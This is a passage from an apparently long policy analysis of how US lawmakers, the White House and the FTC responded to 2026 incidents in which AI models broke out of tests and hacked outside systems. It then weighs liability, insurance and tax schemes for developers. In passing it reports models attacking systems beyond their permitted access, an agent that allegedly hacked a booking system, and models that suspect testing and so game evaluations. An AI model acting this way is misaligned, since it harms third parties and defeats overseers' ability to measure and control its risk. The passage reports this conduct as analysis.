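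However, the proposal's power to block releases would not have prevented any of the breaches, because they all happened during testing, and OpenAI never meant to release its prototype. Cruz also described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out hacking by an AI agent. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test for dangerous hacking ability as well. A duty of care could have covered the tests, but only if the final text applied it to development as well as to finished products.

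Two other senators, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Why the talks stalled

The optimism lasted about a day. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. By September 16, the chance to act before the election was almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

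According to Cruz, the immediate reason was that the two parties had not agreed on a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified the main dispute as who would run the safety tests. Whoever runs the tests largely decides what counts as safe. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would check their models. Thune wanted safeguards that would not harm America's position in the AI race.

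The override of state laws was another likely obstacle, as it had been for the House draft. Twenty organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16 asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Its signers called these demands a minimum, so the bill under discussion would have lost some of the most committed supporters of AI regulation.

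President Trump also made a deal less attractive. On September 14 he said that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as a hint that he would not sign new rules for AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also linked the lack of consensus to his opposition. A Republican senator who compromised with Democrats would have risked the president's anger for a bill that might not become law.

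The short calendar was the least important cause. The House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 election and the Senate for three. The shortage of time was partly a choice, since Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and then canceled it to concentrate on child safety. If the negotiators had agreed on a text in September, the committee could at least have voted on it, but they were still settling the basic terms. In 1937 and 1962, by contrast, Congress had drug bills ready.

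By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Unlike the breaches, data centers had angered voters directly.

### The White House accord

On the day news of the stall appeared, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of the main AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the signers. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a board committee review the results. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026)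 adds that the accord covers protections against unintended access to computer systems, which is what went wrong in July.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it. It is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out, although its text allows that Congress might later turn the steps into law. The promises Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023 were not legally enforceable either. The outside auditors are an improvement, but no one can fine a company that ignores them.

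### Trump's changing statements

Trump's tone changed several times that fall. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

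The president's policy changed much less than his tone. He moved from dismissing the danger to saying that someone should manage it, but none of these statements committed him to signing a law that binds developers. They may still matter, because accepting "guardrails" leaves him room to sign a modest bill.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act without Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

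A subpoena is a legal order, so this was the most forceful federal response of the period. It was also an awkward fit, because consumer protection law covers companies that mislead customers about their safeguards but has no specific rules for containing a dangerous model during a test. Anthropic still warned that the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

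### What was law by early December

Cantwell issued a framework for AI legislation in October, and members of the House made plans of their own in November. These remained proposals:

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Senate duty of care and power to block models | September | None; the talks had stalled by September 29 |
| White House accord | September 29 | None; companies signed voluntarily |
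| Cantwell's framework | October | None; proposal |
| FTC subpoenas | Confirmed in October | Binding, under existing law |
| House plans | November | None; proposals |

The November election improved the prospects for a law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they can choose the committee chairs, hold hearings and demand documents. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though state laws would continue to differ. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats will need either his consent or many Republican votes.

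### Did the breaches work as a focusing event?

The breaches fit Birkland's definition well because they were sudden and could clearly lead to worse harm. Within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, senior senators from both parties were discussing a power to block models. The 20 organizations cited the summer's incidents as a reason to act, and Rozen listed the hacking reports as one cause of the pressure on Congress.

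The Senate talks gained momentum seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only two days after Coxon's posts, which suggests that the breaches were not the only cause. The August recess explains some of the delay. An election was also approaching, and from September 12 the developers' own calls for a slowdown added to the pressure. The breaches probably helped Coxon's warning spread so widely by making it believable, but there is no way to measure how much each contributed.

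Skeptics can reply that the breaches were too small and too quickly contained to change anyone's incentives. Suppose they cost the victims $20 million in total, which is only a guess, and one developer had to pay all of it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three and a half hours. The risk of such a bill would not justify delaying an important model by a month.

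The developers changed how they test. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and later searched about 481 million records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described further changes at the end of August. OpenAI tightened its controls and accepted that this would slow its research. Through lost time and bad publicity, the breaches may well have harmed the two companies more than the victims. If so, developers already have enough reason to prevent accidents of this size. But the breaches did not increase what a developer would lose in a disaster whose damages exceed what it can pay.

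Better testing did not remove the underlying fault either. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that simulated behavior may not predict real-world behavior, and its released models have safeguards that the tests left out. The company continued to release more capable models in the fall, despite its calls for an industry-wide slowdown.

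Investors may have put more pressure on the companies than the breaches did. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, and Smith attributes this partly to the change in Congress. If Smith is right, investors expected regulation to be costly. But a company can avoid that cost either by preventing accidents or by lobbying against new rules, so a falling share price does not necessarily make the company safer.

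The evidence supports the first reading for the agenda and the second for legislation. The breaches gave senators who already wanted a law a strong argument, but unlike the *Exxon Valdez* spill, they did not make delay embarrassing for anyone else. No senator had to explain the stalled talks to a victim's family, and the president needed only a voluntary accord to show that he had responded.

A limited accident can lead to stricter rules quickly if a regulator already has the power to write them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order changes at other plants after Three Mile Island because Congress had given it authority over reactors years earlier. No American agency had similar authority over frontier models in 2026. The FTC could investigate whether OpenAI and Anthropic had misled their customers, but it could not set safety standards for their future tests.

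## Making developers pay: liability, insurance and tax proposals

The Trump administration prefers to keep AI developers careful through lawsuits rather than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But an American victim would struggle to win such a lawsuit and could not collect more than the developer owned. Lawyers and economists have proposed stricter liability, shared liability, compulsory insurance and taxes. The proposals differ most in whether they would change a developer's behavior before a disaster that was too large for anyone to compensate or that left no survivors.

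### What a victim must prove now

The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Most victims would therefore have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

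A breach is hard to prove because nobody has settled what a reasonably careful AI developer does. Companies are still working out how to test agents, and a developer can point out that its rivals took the same precautions. Courts can find a whole industry careless, as a federal appeals court did in a 1932 ruling on tugboats that went to sea without radios. But radios were cheap and clearly useful, whereas experts disagree about which AI precautions work.

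The developer also holds most of the evidence. The EU's withdrawn liability directive would have let courts order its disclosure. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes manage without disclosure. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the incident alone. This reasoning is weaker when even a careful company could not have prevented the failure. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders.

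Several parties often contribute to the same harm. In one Australian case, a user asked an AI agent to get them a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The victim could blame the user, the company that built the agent, or the developer of the underlying model. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents for dividing liability among them. When a criminal uses a model, the developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse.

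In many states, courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company that paid specialists to clean up after an intrusion but suffered no injury or property damage might recover nothing, even if it proved the developer was careless.

Other kinds of claim have gaps too. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Product liability is more promising. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But product liability normally applies to things a company sells or supplies, and OpenAI never meant to release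 the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

Existing law still has some effect. Calo expects negligence claims to push developers towards stronger testing, as they have in computer security. OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT by August 2026, and more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could pay for the harms at issue in these cases.

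### Strict liability

Strict liability would let victims recover damages without proving carelessness. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defends this rule and compares training and deploying advanced AI with blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities, for which courts already impose strict liability. At a hearing described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

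The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for precautions that no court would think to demand. Suppose a developer does everything the law requires, but a 0.2% chance remains of an accident costing $10 billion, which is an expected harm of $20 million. A new line of safety research would cost $5 million and halve the risk. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for the accident, so the research would save it nothing. Under strict liability, the research would cut its expected liability by $10 million, so the developer would fund it. A developer usually knows more than a judge about which research might help, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

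The main drawback of liability is that a developer would pay for the harm it does to outsiders without being rewarded for the benefits it brings them. Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* sets out the argument that AI companies cannot afford expensive liability because they do not capture all the value they provide. The government could instead subsidize useful work directly, so that everyone could see the size of both the subsidy and the liability. Excusing developers from liability is a worse subsidy because it gives the most help to those with the most dangerous models.

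Strict liability would not by itself change what developers do about the largest risks. In the earlier example of a company the size of Anthropic, victims always won in court, yet the company took into account only $8.75 billion of an $80 billion expected loss, because it could not pay the rest.

### Extra damages for near misses

To address this problem, Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an accident does limited harm but could easily have been far worse, he would let courts add punitive damages to stand in for the compensation that nobody could pay after a catastrophe. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) again called for legal changes to make developers answer for catastrophic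 risks.

In simplified form, the right amount is

extra damages = p × (L − W) ÷ r,

where r is the chance of a near miss for which a victim successfully sues. As before, p is the chance of a disaster, L is the harm and W is what the company can pay.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing a $110 billion disaster. It could not pay $100 billion of the damage, so the expected unpaid harm is $100 million. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the extra damages for a near miss should be $1 billion. The developer then expects to pay $100 million for near misses and $10 million for the disaster, which equals the full expected harm. A precaution that halved both chances would save it $55 million, compared with $5 million under ordinary strict liability.

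The method works even for extinction, because the company pays while there are still courts and plaintiffs. But it works only if near misses are fairly common. For the Anthropic-sized company, the expected unpaid harm was about $71 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the extra damages are about $710 billion, which the company could just about pay. If the chance is below about 4%, the damages exceed everything the company has, so it is judgment-proof against the near miss as well.

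Weil's method also assumes that the precautions that prevent near misses would prevent catastrophes too. After the breaches of 2026, a developer could make another breach less likely by checking that its test computers were disconnected from the internet, but this would do little to reduce a model's tendency to attack any system it could reach. Weil would therefore give the most weight to cases where preventing the near miss would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, but a jury might struggle to identify them.

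Developers might also stop looking for near misses. Anthropic would have been much less eager to search its own records for break-ins if each discovery could cost it $1 billion. To counter this, the law could punish concealment more heavily. If outsiders discover a fifth of hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $5 billion for disclosure to be cheaper. A discount for prompt reporting would also help.

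The US Constitution may be a greater obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's damages would be lawful. If a breach caused $20 million of harm, a ratio of nine would allow $180 million in punitive damages, a tiny fraction of $710 billion. Courts may also consider harm that could have happened, which leaves some room for larger awards. Congress could make the extra sum a penalty owed to the government, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

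### Making rivals pay what a failed developer cannot

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. The riskiest companies would pay the largest shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from state funds that make insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor. The pool for American nuclear reactors is similar, but it charges every large reactor the same amount and caps the total.

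Suppose a developer with $1 trillion in assets causes $3 trillion of harm. Four rivals must find the other $2 trillion:

| | Share | Payment | Expected cost if the chance of disaster is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 40% | $800 billion | $4 billion |
| Rival B | 30% | $600 billion | $3 billion |
| Rival C | 20% | $400 billion | $2 billion |
| Rival D | 10% | $200 billion | $1 billion |

The four rivals together face $10 billion in expected losses from the first company's risk of disaster. Suppose a new safety tool would cost $3 billion and halve that risk. It would save the first company $2.5 billion and Rival A $2 billion, so neither would build it alone. But it would save all five companies a total of $7.5 billion, so they would gain by sharing the cost. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices, share safety tools and perhaps insure one another, as many large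 American law firms do. He suggests explicitly exempting this cooperation from antitrust law.

Critics may worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has paid everything it has. The company then loses as much as it would under ordinary liability, so its incentive to be careful is unchanged. Any improvement must come from pressure by its rivals, who may not know about its secret work and cannot stop it from releasing a model. Friedman argues that moral hazard could even help, since companies that expect recklessness from a rival have more reason to watch it.

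Friedman also sees a case for charging rivals before the responsible company is bankrupt, because bankruptcy might halt work that is close to an important safety discovery or let a less scrupulous competitor buy the company's technology. This exception could do harm, because a developer that expected the government to judge it too valuable to fail would take more risks, and every frontier developer could claim to be close to a discovery.

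The scheme could raise much less than the table suggests. If an AI system killed millions of people, investors would probably abandon the other developers too, and those developers' assets would shrink just when victims needed the money. It would also be hard to collect from Chinese companies under an American law. As Friedman acknowledges, rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first company liable.

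Shared liability would therefore change how companies behave before some disasters too large for any one of them to pay for. If the damages exceeded the industry's combined assets, the judgment-proof problem would return. The scheme adds no deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect from the rival companies.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge a careless developer more every year, without waiting for an accident. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and could reduce that chance to 0.2%. Without insurance, the most it can lose is $1 billion, so the improvement is worth only $3 million a year to it. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the improvement would save it $300 million a year by cutting its annual premium from $500 million to $200 million (leaving out the insurer's costs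 and profit).

This works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Otherwise both pay the same premium, and insurance makes them less careful because they no longer fear a large loss. Trout says insurers' success at reducing harm depends on which of these two effects is stronger. Insurers can inspect clients, require precautions, refuse cover and pay for safety research. They have also sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or rewarded companies for filling in forms.

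Trout expects insurance to do the most good against catastrophes that harm third parties. Customers punish a company whose product hurts them, so an insurer has less to correct when the victims are customers. People also tend to ignore rare disasters, and the optimistic founders of young companies may do so more than most, but an insurer has to price those risks every year.

He does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear without a law. He would require a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies leave out, which he prefers to a broad requirement to buy modest cover for every sort of AI accident. One specialized insurer would serve them all, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Competing insurers might cut prices and relax their inspections, but the members of a mutual would have a reason to keep inspections strict, since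 they would pay for one another's disasters. He would also forbid a developer to buy the cover from an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would in effect be insuring itself.

Ordinary insurers have moved to limit their coverage of AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Insurers fear that one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, whereas house fires and car accidents mostly happen independently.

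Critics doubt that anyone can price a disaster that has never happened. Nuclear insurance offers some reassurance, because insurers estimated the risk of a meltdown better than the government did. But reactors changed slowly and resembled one another, while a frontier model may be obsolete before its insurer has finished studying it. An insurer could still start with a guess and adjust the premium based on inspections, which might be more valuable than the premium itself.

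Insurance also covers harm only up to a limit, as Anthropic warned its investors. The premium doesn't reflect any harm above that limit. A policy that pays at most $100 billion costs the same whether the worst case is a $200 billion accident or human extinction, if the two are equally likely. Compulsory insurance could therefore prevent extinction only indirectly, if the precautions an insurer required to protect its own money also happened to reduce that risk. Friedman would have insurance pay first and charge rival developers only for the remainder. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, recommends further study of combining several approaches.

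### A tax on expected harm

A corrective tax avoids the ceiling because the developer pays for the risk whether or not the disaster happens. Faivre and Cen add that the money could pay for regulators, who struggle to compete with AI companies for staff. Taxes also have a political advantage because the Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

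Most of the taxes under discussion have purposes other than reducing AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public investment fund. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centers' electricity use. Neither tax would fall if a developer became more careful, and a developer that ran more safety tests in Virginia would owe slightly more because the tests use electricity. A tax on computing power would also favor developers that, like Anthropic, have learned to reach dangerous abilities with less of it.

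Setting a tax on catastrophic risk requires an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. One approach is to average their estimates. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm that the developer could not pay for. On a panel of ten experts, four put the chance at 0.01%, five at 0.1% and one at 1%. The average is 0.154%, so a tax equal to the expected uncovered harm would be $1.54 billion. The expert who gave the 1% estimate accounts for $1 billion of that. Without that expert, the tax would be $600 million.

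The average is the right figure for a government that gives each expert equal weight and wants to charge for expected harm. Using the median, 0.1%, would ignore how much worse things are if the pessimist is right. But averaging gives both sides a strong reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

A government could avoid part of the dispute by taxing differences in risk between models. Experts who cannot agree whether a model's risk is 0.1% or 1% might still agree that a rival's model is safer by 0.05 percentage points. The developer of the riskier model would then pay $500 million more than its rival, whatever the true level of risk. This rewards developers for being safer than their rivals, but it does not discourage development when every model is too dangerous.

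In 1971, the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed another way to tax pollution. The government sets a target and raises the tax until companies meet it, without measuring the harm in dollars. For AI, the target might be how often models break out of a test environment. But developers would be tempted to train models to pass the test, and recent models often suspect they are being tested, so the measured risk could fall while the actual risk stayed the same.

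Even a tax is hard to apply to the risk of extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A developer whose model had a 1-in-85,000 chance of causing this would owe $40 billion, the company's entire gain in the earlier example. At any higher estimate of the risk, the tax would work as a ban. A government that believed such an estimate would probably do better to block the model directly, because a company with enough money or confidence might pay the tax and go ahead.

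Still, a developer would pay the tax before any disaster, as with an insurance premium. The tax could keep rising with the possible harm, whereas a premium stops rising once that harm exceeds the amount of cover. If good precautions reduced the tax, it would change developers' behavior even where a disaster would leave no one alive to sue. It would also fall only on the developer that takes the risk, like the charge on the first to deploy in Tan's race model.

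### Slower adoption where harm is irreversible

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman first ask, without considering prices, how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove dangerous. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, but some businesses that have adopted the technology can't stop using it after the harm appears. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as experience shows that it is safe.

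The case for adopting AI slowly depends on whether the harm it might do can be reversed. Suppose that using a new kind of AI throughout the economy would bring $10 billion a year, but has a 5% chance of doing $1 trillion of irreversible damage. The expected loss from adopting it everywhere would be $50 billion. If a tenth of the economy tried it for two years first, society would give up $18 billion of benefits, but the expected loss would fall to $5 billion. The trial would leave society $27 billion better off in expectation. Now suppose that people could quickly abandon the technology, so that the damage from adopting it everywhere would be only $100 billion. The expected loss would then be $5 billion, and the trial would cost more than it saved.

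They find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a more promising technology should be adopted more slowly, because society would have more to lose by the time it discovered the danger. Companies that do not pay for the damage adopt the technology too fast. Taxing every use at the same rate would help but generally would not be enough, because some industries are riskier than others. The government might also have to keep AI out of the most dangerous uses for longer.

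The model suits harms that grow with use, such as a hidden fault in software that runs hospitals and banks. It fits a rogue AI model less well, because the breaches of 2026 happened during tests, before any public adoption, and a sufficiently capable AI model might do its full damage from a single laboratory. The same reasoning could still apply inside the laboratory, where a developer could give a new AI model access to the internet or to important computer systems only as evidence of its safety accumulated. The rule would then take effect before an unsurvivable disaster, but an inspector would have to check that developers obeyed it. Foreign rivals could also go faster, which gives American developers an argument against any delay.

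### Bills that would widen or limit liability

None of the bills in Congress adopts the more ambitious ideas. Most would settle who is liable and what a victim must prove:

| Proposal | Effect on developers |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Victims could sue over defective AI products |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, 2026) | Liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities |
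| CLAIM Act (House draft, 2026) | Liable for harm even after taking reasonable care |
| RISE Act (Senate, 2025) | Protected from some claims over professionals' errors |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Protected from some claims over mass deaths and very large losses |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would allow victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act*. A victim would not always have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A business that merely used the system could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*,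 2025). This would direct most claims to the developer, the company best able to make the model safer.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on developers and on businesses that use their systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) found that the bill would override certain state laws while letting states offer greater protection, so it might not produce the single national rule that its supporters want.

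The breaches led to more specific proposals. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and users civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had described his plan as covering "reckless" design. If courts read the bill that way, victims would have to prove more than ordinary negligence. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with Hawley on federal legislation, without endorsing his bill.

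On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the June draft on audits, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The proposal comes closest to Weil's strict liability. A company such as Hugging Face would no longer have to argue over what a careful developer would have done. But strict liability doesn't increase a developer's assets, so the CLAIM Act would help much more with the next breach than with a disaster costing trillions.

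The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would reduce developers' liability. A developer that published certain information about its product would be immune from liability for errors that occurred when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used it. The text on Congress.wiki makes exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work. The immunity has some logic, because a doctor can check an AI system's advice before a patient relies on it. Most of the people at risk from a catastrophe would have no professional checking the model's output for them.

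The Illinois bill proposed to shield frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In the earlier example, such a shield would remove the company's $8.75 billion of expected liability, and with it the main financial reason to hold back a dangerous model. Congress also limited liability for nuclear accidents, but in return it guaranteed a fund to compensate victims, and it had a regulator inspect the reactors.

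Democrats were preparing further bills on liability and independent testing for January 2027, when they take control of Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Independent testing would do more than liability to change how developers handle the risk of a disaster they could never pay for, as long as someone had the power to act on a failed test.
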